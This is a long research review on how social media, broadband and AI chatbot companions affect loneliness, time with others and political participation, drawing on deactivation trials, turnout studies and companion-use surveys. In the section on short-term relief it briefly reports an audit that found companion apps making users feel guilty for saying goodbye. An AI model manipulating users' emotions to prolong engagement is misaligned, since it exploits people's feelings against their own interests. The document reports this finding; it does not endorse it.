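An earlier and much smaller trial of 2,897 users, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues, had people leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. News knowledge fell by a similar amount and well-being rose. Unlike the later trial, it found a significant drop in polarization on issues, of 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest the results differ because a presidential election surrounds people with politics whether or not they use Facebook, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

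People who left Facebook in the 2018 trial also spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. This supports the first half of the displacement argument, that the product takes up time people would otherwise spend with others. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots. Neither Facebook trial supports the second half of the argument, that time with friends leads to civic action.

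Later trials mostly agree on knowledge and mood. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) found both effects during the 2022 French presidential election. *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything* (Zengin) reports on a trial in which researchers offered half of 4,278 Americans money to leave Facebook for the two weeks before the 2024 election. The trial found little sign that the platform was doing dramatic damage. An app that reminded people to read balanced news also mostly had no effect.

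The best evidence from outside rich countries concerns WhatsApp. In *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, researchers paid people in Brazil, India and South Africa to limit their WhatsApp use for four weeks before an election, either by avoiding photos, videos and audio or by using it for only a few minutes a day. According to *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025), 2,220 people finished the study. Compared with the control group, those who cut back saw less misinformation and less uncivil argument, kept up less with political news and felt better, but their political attitudes were no different.

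*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a four-week trial on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which people who stopped using the app reported worse mental health, unlike those who left Facebook or Instagram. Their opinions became neither more nor less polarized. If Douyin does comfort its users, it is more likely than Facebook to make them politically passive, though the trial didn't examine whether it does.

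The results of adding social media are consistent with the results of taking it away. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) assigned young Americans to follow particular online creators during the 2024 campaign. Those who followed mostly apolitical creators learned roughly half as much about current politics as those who followed political ones, though they didn't necessarily think they were paying more attention. Similarly, East Germans picked up news about pollution from channels they watched for the films.

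### Is it the tuning or the platform?

Quitting Facebook removes both a ranking system tuned for engagement and a place where friends, campaigners and news outlets can reach a person. The claim is that the tuning does harm, whereas the gains in knowledge and participation could come entirely from the contact.

The WhatsApp result suggests that much of the gain in knowledge does not depend on ranking. Messages there travel through private chats and groups, with no ranked feed, and people who cut back still lost touch with the news. Another trial in the 2020 project showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of ranking them. According to Iyer's summary, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but about three months of this produced no significant change in polarization, news knowledge or turnout. On Facebook, the change nearly halved the uncivil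 content people saw and raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. On Douyin, people who switched off personalization used the app less even after the trial ended, again with no change in polarization.

So these trials are a poor defence of engagement-maximizing design, because a less engaging Facebook might inform and mobilize people about as well as the current one. They are also evidence against the idea that politics would quickly revive if platforms stopped maximizing engagement.

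### What a few people leaving can't show

Critics of social media can fairly reply that paying a few people to leave doesn't undo a platform's effects on the society around them. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes this argument about teenagers' mental health, but it applies to politics too.

An invented example shows how much a trial could miss. Suppose that in a town without Facebook, 20% of adults attend a public meeting each year. Using Facebook lowers a person's own chance by 1 percentage point. Living in a town where everyone uses it lowers the chance by another 8 points, because the clubs that used to hold the meetings have closed. Attendance in the Facebook town is then 11%, and:

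- if one person leaves, that person's chance rises from 11% to 12%, an effect of 1 point;
- if Facebook had never come, everyone's chance would be 20%, a difference of 9 points.

A deactivation experiment would correctly measure the 1 point but miss the other 8. Felton compares such an experiment to one resident giving up cigarettes in a badly ventilated building full of smokers.

The effect that the trials don't measure could also have the opposite sign from the one they do. Someone who quits Facebook while others stay signs fewer petitions because the petitions are on Facebook. If everybody left, campaigners would go back to email, telephones and doorsteps, and the fall in participation that Allcott and colleagues found might disappear or even become a rise. The trials don't rule this out, so it is safe to say that the platforms add political activity only for individuals in a society already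 organized around them.

Some direct evidence suggests that people value other apps differently when everyone leaves a platform than when they leave by themselves. In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young users how much they would have to be paid to give up another app for four weeks. When users imagined leaving TikTok by themselves, they valued Snapchat about the same as before. When they imagined a ban on everyone, the share who valued Snapchat more exceeded the share who valued it less by 15 percentage points, partly because they expected their friends to go there.

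More than 800 students at the University of Chicago agreed to limit their combined use of TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps, compared with 1 to 4 minutes in some trials where people quit alone. There was no randomized control group, so the figure is rough. Still, the result only partly supports the critics, because it suggests that when a whole community leaves one product, most of the time saved may go to its competitors, and that people would spend that time on civic life only if they gave up social apps altogether.

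The trials are also short, and there is little evidence on longer exposure. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) altered people's feeds on three platforms for about six months around the 2024 American election. This reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations, almost exactly the 2020 estimate for five weeks off Facebook, which gives no sign that effects build up over time. But the participants still had a feed, and the generational changes Putnam described took decades.

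The timing of the trials probably also makes the platforms look better than they otherwise would. Most trials ran just before a national election, when feeds carry more politics than usual and campaigns are spending heavily to reach voters through them. At other times, leaving Facebook might reduce a person's political activity very little, because there would be less to miss. AI risk has to compete for attention at those times too. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, has planned a trial in 23 countries with more than 8,000 people, who would cut back on social media for two weeks. Its four main outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to hostility, attitudes to other groups and well-being, not political participation.

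## Internet access, voter turnout and protest

When a town gets broadband, it becomes available to nearly everyone and stays for years, so comparing towns can capture community-wide effects that deactivation experiments miss. In the 2000s, broadband lowered turnout in West Germany, England and Italy, though the effect in Italy later disappeared. Studies also link social networks in Russia and mobile phones in Africa to more protest.

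### How broadband lowered turnout

Early broadband in Germany ran over the copper wire between a building and its local telephone exchange, and did not work if the wire was longer than about 4,200 metres. Engineers had chosen most West German exchange sites in the 1960s for phone service, which the length of the wire did not affect. *E-lections* (Falck, Gold and Heblich, 2014) compared small municipalities served by the same exchange, some within the limit and some beyond it. The share of households that could get broadband was about 14 percentage points lower in the municipalities beyond the limit.

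Going from no broadband to full availability lowered turnout by about 3.6 percentage points. Between the late 1990s and the elections of 2004 to 2008, availability in these municipalities rose by 77 points. That implies a fall of 0.77 × 3.6 = 2.8 points, more than a third of the actual 7.5-point fall in turnout. Before broadband arrived, turnout had changed similarly in both groups of municipalities, which makes it more likely that broadband caused the difference. In East Germany, where some areas had fibre lines incompatible with broadband, Falck and colleagues found no clear effect, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the one in the West.

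Gentzkow thought that American television lowered turnout by drawing people away from newspapers and radio. In Germany, people turned away from television instead. Survey respondents with broadband watched less of it and spent about 80 minutes longer on entertainment on Sundays, when Germans vote. Both results are only borderline significant, but they fit the turnout data, because television was the main source of national political news and turnout fell clearly only in state and federal elections.

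*Internet and Politics* (Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti, 2019) found a larger effect in English local elections from 2006 to 2010. It used rainfall to estimate the effect of broadband, because rain damages telephone networks and makes broadband more expensive to provide, and it adjusted for rain during the campaign and on election day. Each additional percentage point of households with broadband lowered turnout, which averaged 43%, by about 0.21 points. This is nearly six times the German effect, and it can't hold for large changes. At that rate, the rise in British broadband from 6% of households in 2003 to 74% in 2011 would have cut turnout by 14 points. The estimate comes from small differences between neighbouring wards, and it is better evidence that broadband lowered turnout than of the size of the drop.

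Turnout fell most in wards with many young or less educated residents. These groups were also less likely to get news online, so they had less to replace the local newspapers that broadband was displacing.

### Did councils respond to the missing voters?

Gavazza and colleagues also tested whether lower turnout changed what governments did, which few studies of media attempt. In 113 English local authorities, each additional percentage point of broadband penetration was associated with at least 0.26% less council spending and 0.29% less local tax. Spending fell most on social housing and social services, which matter most to less educated residents, and least on education.

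If this is right, politicians noticed who had stopped voting and spent less on them. That would be some of the best evidence for the last step in the claim, that lower participation weakens the government's response. However, Gavazza and colleagues call the spending results less conclusive than those on turnout. Council budgets are also an imperfect guide to AI policy, because a tenant who needs a repair loses something specific when the council ignores them, while the benefits of AI safety are spread across everyone, so no group that stops voting has an equally obvious claim on them.

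These studies also provide little evidence about the effects of tuning technology for engagement. The German data come from a period when the web was mostly linked pages and social media played little part in election campaigns. Broadband gave people access to far more entertainment, but ranking systems mostly did not select what they saw.

### Italian voters came back

In Italy, the fall in turnout was temporary. In *Politics 2.0*, Sobbrio, Durante and Campante (2013) estimated broadband's effect using each municipality's distance from a higher-level telephone exchange, which affected the cost of laying the fibre that broadband needed. Distance could be related to politics for other reasons, so they checked whether that relationship changed once broadband became available.

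Between the elections of 1996–2001 and those of 2006–2008, an increase in broadband coverage from zero to at least 50% lowered turnout by two to three percentage points. Parties outside the two main coalitions lost the most votes. Sobbrio and colleagues conclude that the people who stopped voting were disenchanted with mainstream politics but still cared about politics.

Some of these people apparently turned to protest instead. Broadband encouraged the growth of local protest groups that met through the website Meetup, and these groups later came together as the Five Star Movement. The movement began to appear on local ballots in 2008, more often in places with broadband. In 2013 it won more votes than any other party, and the effect of broadband on turnout almost disappeared. Sobbrio and colleagues describe this as "turning exit back into voice", meaning that people who had stopped voting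 began to vote again.

In *Internet and voting in the social media era*, Poy and Schüller (2020) found that broadband raised turnout in national elections in the province of Trento in northern Italy. They used the staged upgrade of the network across rural municipalities to estimate the effect, and identified social media use as a major reason for it. Trento is one small province, but the result suggests that early findings about a technology can be a poor guide to its later effects.

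Building a movement out of the voters who had dropped out took time. If AI companions lower participation at first, political entrepreneurs may eventually reach their users too. But a recovery that takes five or ten years would come too late to affect the decisions governments make about AI in the meantime.

### VK and the Russian protests

The best-known evidence that a social network can increase protest comes from Russia, although a data error has weakened it. Pavel Durov launched VK, the country's most popular network, in 2006, soon after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University. He first invited students there, and they brought in friends and relatives from their home towns. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) therefore uses the number of students each city sent to the university during Durov's years there as an instrument for VK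 use, adjusting for the numbers sent a few years earlier and later.

In December 2011, fraud in parliamentary elections set off protests across Russia. According to the original estimates, a 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. Cities where VK later became popular had not been unusually prone to protest before the network existed.

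In *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities, which distorted two of the variables they adjusted for, each city's distance to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the number of students barely predicted VK use any more.

| Distances adjusted for | Increase in VK users from 10% more students |
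|---|---|
| Straight lines to both cities, with the errors | about 1.3% |
| Straight lines to both cities, corrected | about 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Corrected straight line to just one of the cities | about 0.9 to 1.2% |
| Driving distances to both cities | about 1.4% |

An instrument that barely changes exposure can't be used to measure the effect of that exposure. In the corrected version of the original analysis, the data were compatible with almost any effect of VK on protest. Enikolopov and colleagues attribute the problem to the 0.98 correlation between the two distances. They prefer driving distances, which restore the link, and say that all their conclusions still hold.

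Their explanation is reasonable but not completely convincing. Overlap between two adjustments should mainly make their separate effects hard to estimate. Yet both distances remained strong predictors of VK use, and the estimate for students shrank without becoming less precise. Being closer to one city than the other may itself have mattered. Even after the correction, cities that had sent more students in Durov's years still had more protests, while the numbers sent in earlier and later years made no clear difference. This pattern is hard to explain without VK, but the size of the effect is now much less certain.

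### More protest from more contented people

In Russian cities where more people used VK, pro-government candidates and parties won more votes in 2008, 2011 and 2012. In a survey taken weeks before the 2011 election, people in those cities were also less likely to say they were ready to protest. These results depend on the same instrument, but they resemble what Kern and Hainmueller found in East Germany, except that in Russia protest rose.

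The size of a protest depends on how many people are unhappy and what share of them turn up. Suppose that in a city of 100,000, 5% of people are angry enough to protest and 10% of those do, so 500 people protest. A social network then reduces the angry share to 4% but helps 30% of those people find one another and agree on a time and place. Fewer people are angry, but 1,200 now protest. A product can therefore pacify most of its users and still strengthen collective action, as long as it helps the remaining dissatisfied people coordinate.

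Enikolopov and colleagues have some evidence that VK increased protest by helping people coordinate. Its effect was greater in larger cities, where strangers have more trouble coordinating, and appeared only once enough people had joined. Larger cities also had less protest when their users were split between VK and Facebook. People discussed the election fraud on both networks, so this finding is easier to explain if people needed to be on the same network to organize than if VK mainly provided information.

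If coordination matters most, AI companions look worse than social networks. Two people with the same worry about AI can find each other on VK, but if each tells a chatbot instead, neither learns about the other. Their conversations might leave them better informed or more determined, but they would still need another way to find each other.

### Phones, grievances and trust

Across Africa, older mobile phones without feeds had a similar effect. Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology* summarizes research by Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei on the spread of 2G networks from 1998 to 2012. These networks mainly carried calls and text messages. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in areas with frequent lightning. Manacorda and Tesei used this difference to estimate how coverage affected protest.

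Phones increased protest only during economic downturns. When a country's growth fell by about four percentage points, protests rose by 8 to 23% more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none. Surveys suggest that better information and easier coordination each accounted for about half of the effect, which was greater in countries that weren't democracies and where the state controlled the media.

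By analogy, phones and social networks should help most after an AI accident or a wave of layoffs, when many people already have a grievance. They may help much less with a danger that most people have not yet felt.

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys from 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They found that the spread of 3G reduced approval of the government, but only where the internet was uncensored. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties did not benefit.

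This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet generally pacifies people, but its implications for AI are less clear. Governments probably deserved to lose some of that trust, since 3G also made people more aware of real corruption. People who distrust their government might demand that it stand up to AI companies. They might also doubt that it could regulate those companies competently and oppose giving it the power to try.

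### A message to 61 million people

*A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Robert Bond and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest experiment on whether a platform can increase voting, which took place on Facebook during the American midterm elections on 2 November 2010. About 60 million adults saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. Of two random groups of about 600,000 people each, one saw the same message without the friends and the other saw no message.

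Bond and colleagues checked a sample of people against public voting records. Those who saw a message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no message. The message without faces had no detectable effect. They estimate that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, or 0.14% of the voting-age population, including votes from friends who were influenced indirectly. Most of the extra votes come from this indirect effect, which is harder to measure.

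The effect on each person was tiny, but the message cost almost nothing to send and could influence a close election. The result is consistent with the later finding that leaving Facebook for several weeks has no detectable effect on turnout, because that trial measured ordinary use, whereas this message was a deliberate prompt on election day. A company with this much attention can direct some of it towards civic action, but it may not choose to do so for a campaign to regulate its own AI products.

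### What the wider literature finds

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald and colleagues (2023) reviewed 496 studies in *A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence on Digital Media and Democracy*. Most of the studies linked digital media to more political participation and knowledge, but also to less trust in institutions, more polarization and more support for populists. The benefits were clearest in autocracies and new democracies, and the harms were clearest in established democracies.

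That pattern fits fragmentation better than pacification. More people take part, but they trust institutions less and disagree more, which could make it harder for a country to settle on any AI policy.

The review is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Many of the studies are correlational, and "participation" covers everything from voting to posting online, so a rise in one activity can hide a fall in another. The term "digital media" is just as broad, and few of the studies separate the effect of ranking posts for engagement from the effect of being online.

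### Large protests and lasting organizations

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that digital tools make it easy to gather a crowd but don't give the crowd a way to make decisions. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, food and a sound system. They learned to work together and showed politicians that they could do other difficult things. A movement that fills a square a few days after an online post has skipped this work. It may keep repeating its first tactic, because nobody has the authority to choose another or to negotiate. Tufekci calls this a "tactical freeze" and describes how it happened in the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul.

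On this view, politicians can learn less from the size of a protest than they used to. A march of 200,000 people once proved there was an organization behind it that could also run a boycott or campaign against a legislator, but today it might prove only that a post spread widely, and a government can wait for the crowd to go home. The Russian protesters of 2011 wanted a new election and didn't get one, though a better-organized movement might have failed too.

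W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg think loose networks are more capable than this. In *The Logic of Connective Action* (2013), they argue that digital networks can do much of what an organization does, because people who share messages and tools can coordinate without joining anything. Selection bias is also a problem, since people remember the March on Washington because it succeeded and have forgotten many movements that held just as many meetings and won nothing.

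Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful, but it is unclear how much digital organizing contributed. Erica Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that about two thirds of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government succeeded in the 1990s, compared with about one third after 2010. Chenoweth thinks heavy reliance on digital organizing is part of the reason. But armed uprisings also became less successful, which suggests that governments got better at surviving all kinds of opposition.

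The Five Star Movement is a partial counterexample to Tufekci's argument. It grew out of online groups, joined Italy's government in 2018 and the next year introduced a "citizens' income" for poor households, one of its main promises. It did this after becoming a political party with candidates and leaders, ten years after its first local elections. The internet helped it recruit people, but it still had to build an organization.

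A campaign on AI risk might be able to rely on work that advocacy groups have already done. If those groups have a draft law and contacts in the legislature, a few weeks of public anger after an accident could be enough to get the law passed. Without such groups, the anger could fade before anyone turned it into a specific demand.

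## Chatbot companions and time with other people

Experiments suggest that chatbots slightly reduce the time people spend with one another. Americans who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks saw other people in person more often, and French adults who began having daily personal conversations with an AI ate more dinners alone. None of these studies measured voting or attendance at public meetings, so the effect on civic life has to be inferred.

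### How many people use AI as a companion

The number of people who use chatbots for companionship depends on what counts as companionship. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts it at 27% of American adults who use the internet, based on a survey of about 4,000 of them in May 2026. This includes anyone who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes. These purposes include romantic chat, but also asking for personal advice and amusing oneself, so a person who used a chatbot once for fun would be counted.

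Far fewer people rely on chatbots emotionally. Of the 27%, a fifth had turned to AI when they felt lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of adults online. Nearly a third called their chatbot a friend, but 59% said they would rather talk to friends and family, and only 11% preferred AI. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), which covered companion apps in particular, found that 65% of American adults had never used one and 8% were frequent users.

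Use is more common among young people. In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who use AI companions have human friends too.

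In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) reports that, in a German survey of nearly 3,300 adults, people who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life were also lonelier and more socially isolated, particularly men and young people. Neither survey can show whether chatbots made people lonely or lonely people sought out chatbots, as Gallup's researchers acknowledge.

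### Assigning people to talk to a chatbot

The best-known trial, by OpenAI and MIT, can't settle the question either, because everyone in it used a chatbot. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned what people talked about, which was either anything they liked, a daily personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one.

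Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This is the trial's most alarming result, but the researchers did not assign how long people talked. Someone having a bad month might well have talked to the chatbot more and gone out less.

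The assigned voices are more informative because one was designed to be engaging. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 minutes for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. They were less lonely at the end than people who used text and socialized slightly more, though the difference in socializing was not statistically significant. These comparisons adjust for how long people talked, which the voice itself affected, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. At higher daily use, the voices' advantages disappeared. Still, at about six minutes a day, the more engaging chatbot did not clearly reduce how much people socialized.

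A trial with Canadian students included the comparison group that the OpenAI trial lacked. For *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester at university, when many have left their friends behind. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day. Others messaged a chatbot that the researchers instructed to be a supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

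Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, including the one that talked to a chatbot, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC News' *Texting a stranger* (2026) reports that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners and that talking to it eased negative moods. But students were more likely to offer sympathy in return when they were talking to a person. Li thinks the chatbot may have failed to reduce loneliness because students had no chance to give something back.

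Comparing the chatbot with a stranger at the same university is a little unfair to the chatbot, since the stranger can become a friend to have lunch with. But the comparison is the right one for measuring displacement, because a student who talks to a chatbot instead might miss out on that friendship. The trial used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, and a better one might reduce loneliness more.

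### More dinners alone in France

In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. After 28 days, the conversations had made the first group lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and its members ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those assigned to AI spent less time in person with friends and family. They still rated the conversations as pleasant.

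Before the trial, the economists wrote down two opposite predictions in their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*. AI might complement human company by helping people cope with their feelings, in which case they would eat fewer meals alone. Or it might be a convenient substitute for company, in which case they would eat more meals alone, which is what happened.

The direction of these effects is better established than their importance. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations with 8,000 people completing it, so even a very small change can be statistically clear.

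It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. The control group did nothing new, while the other group spent a month thinking about their problems every day. Fréget told Fortune that an AI conversation may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. Keeping a diary might do some of that too. In the OpenAI trial, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, although both groups talked to the same AI. A third group in the French study that kept a diary would have helped separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking about problems every day.

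People whom researchers ask to talk to an AI in a trial may also respond differently from people who seek out a companion. Some of the French participants had presumably never wanted to discuss their feelings with a chatbot.

### Giving up ChatGPT for two weeks

Trials that take AI away from existing users avoid that last problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, researchers at Stanford and two other universities recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked for messages that participants sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

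The table shows how people who stopped for 14 days changed relative to people who stopped for one day. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if stopping had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| How often they saw people in person | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
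| Number of social interactions each day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing each day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.02 |

These effects are modest. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness would move an average person to about the 46th percentile, and a rise of 0.18 in how often they saw people would move them to the 57th. The average increase in time spent socializing was not statistically significant, but the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. People's general mood did not change.

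Surprisingly, the participants were not typical companion users. About 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. When asked afterwards how their social lives had changed, about 8% of those who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks described turning to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and roughly two in five noticed little or no change.

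This result broadens the concern about AI, because displacement may affect the much larger group of people who use it for practical tasks, not just the one adult in twenty who turns to it when lonely. It also weakens the claim about engagement, because a chatbot that answers a question quickly and correctly and then stops would replace a colleague at least as well as one that tries to prolong the conversation. In that case, people would still ask one another for help less often even if AI companies stopped tuning their products for engagement.

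When people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer, while the amount of time they normally spent on it each day made no difference. The researchers suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, since people chose when to open an account.

### How dropouts can create an effect

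The main weakness of the ChatGPT trial is that some people left before the end. Among those who gave up AI for two weeks, 14% did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the control group. The most likely reason for the difference is the bonus, which was $80 for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day.

Uneven attrition can produce an effect where none exists. Suppose that each group starts with 100 people, of whom 40 are lonely, and that giving up AI does nothing:

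- In the two-week group, 6 lonely people and 8 others leave. That leaves 34 lonely people out of 86, or 40%.
- In the control group, 6 lonely people and 20 others leave, perhaps because people with busy social lives can't be bothered to finish for so little money. That leaves 34 lonely people out of 74, or 46%.

Giving up AI now seems to have reduced loneliness by six percentage points. To guard against a misleading result caused by dropouts, the Stanford team compared changes within each person and used the surveys that dropouts had completed before leaving. When they gave extra weight to people who resembled the dropouts, the estimates stayed about the same. This weighting can't correct for things the researchers didn't measure, such as a new relationship that began in the second week.

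The participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own social lives. People who had agreed to give up AI for two weeks might have expected to see more of others, and remembered the period that way. Even so, this trial and the French one found effects of AI use in the same direction, although one took AI away and the other added it, in different countries and with different kinds of use. Bias could explain this agreement only if it distorted both results in the same direction.

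### Following users for a year

Trials of two to four weeks may miss habits that take longer to form. Two studies followed people for a year, though neither assigned anyone to use a chatbot.

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries four times over 12 months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes later, and people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated four months afterwards. Both links were small. Social use did not predict a significant fall in people's general sense of social connection, which is a more stable trait.

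Measuring chatbot use before isolation helps address reverse causation, the possibility that isolation leads to chatbot use, but it doesn't rule out a third factor that causes both. A man whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in March and feel isolated in July, when he would have felt isolated even without the chatbot. Folk told 404 Media that the results suggest a feedback loop but, for this reason, cautioned against calling it a "spiral".

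The other study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented personas such as fictional characters and romantic partners. It surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17). So did people who used chatbots more for companionship (−0.14) and people who told chatbots more about themselves (−0.15).

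A β of −0.15 means that, other things being equal, someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use spent 0.15 standard deviations less time with people in person. On its own, a correlation of that size would account for about 2% of the variation in users' time with others, and jobs, children and where people live presumably account for far more.

This study provides less evidence about the direction of causation than Folk and Dunn's, despite lasting just as long. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only at the second survey, alongside that survey's measure of chatbot use. The data can't distinguish a user who dropped her friends for a chatbot from one who started using a chatbot after her friends moved away. Evidence that heavy use at the start came before a fall in in-person time would help, but getting it requires measuring in-person time at the start as well.

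Attrition is severe here too, since 63% of the users did not answer the second survey. This could bias the results in either direction. If the most absorbed users stopped answering because they had lost interest in everything else, the real link is stronger than it looks. If the users who stopped answering were those whose social lives had recovered, the remaining respondents are more isolated than typical users. In Folk and Dunn's study, 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

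### Companions can bring short-term relief

There is also good evidence that AI companions make people less lonely, at least just after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily use. De Freitas is also willing to criticize companion apps, having led the audit that found them making users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

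These findings are compatible with the trials that found no benefit or harm, because they measure different things. A person can feel less lonely after each chatbot conversation and still be lonelier at the end of a month if the conversations replaced calls to friends. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine for someone who is starving but a poor replacement for meals. The French participants fit this description, since they enjoyed the conversations but ended up worse off.

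They became less satisfied with their lives, and Americans who gave up ChatGPT were in much the same mood as before, which also counts against the idea that companions pacify people. This is not a direct test, because a person can be unhappy with life without being any angrier at the government. But if companions do keep people quiet, lasting contentment is an unlikely reason.

The benefits and harms probably fall on different people. According to Osmonbekov, a New York pilot programme that gave nearly 1,000 older adults a chatbot reported a decline in loneliness. Someone who is housebound and rarely has visitors would lose little time with other people by talking to a chatbot. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) argue in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* that lonely people's age and how they usually form attachments affect how close they become to an AI companion. Nobody yet knows whether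 chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, which Dunn calls an urgent question.

Chatbot companions are most likely to weaken civic life when they replace time with other people. A student who skips a society meeting to talk to a chatbot misses a chance to be drawn into a campaign. But an isolated pensioner loses very little by talking to one instead of watching television, and might even hear about an issue for the first time.

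### From fewer conversations to less participation

None of these trials or panels reports whether people voted, volunteered, joined a group, went to a protest or contacted an official. The French plan's full list of intended outcomes includes the number of lunches eaten alone but no civic activity. No other study appears to have measured the effect of AI companions on such activities. Evidence that less time with people means less political activity therefore has to come from research on other subjects.

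Social contact could matter because people take part in politics when someone asks them to. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady give three main reasons why Americans stay out of politics: they lack the means, they lack the interest, or nobody asks them. Many requests come from friends and colleagues, who are harder to ignore than an email. People also notice what those around them do. In a Facebook experiment with 61 million people, a reminder to vote raised turnout only when it included the faces of friends who had voted.

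David Nickerson (2008) tested this influence face to face in *Is Voting Contagious?* Before the 2002 primaries in Denver and Minneapolis, canvassers visited households with two registered voters. Whoever answered the door was randomly assigned to hear either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, an appeal to recycle. Nickerson looked up both people in the official voting records. The appeal to vote raised turnout among those who heard it, and about 60% of that increase carried over to the other person in the household.

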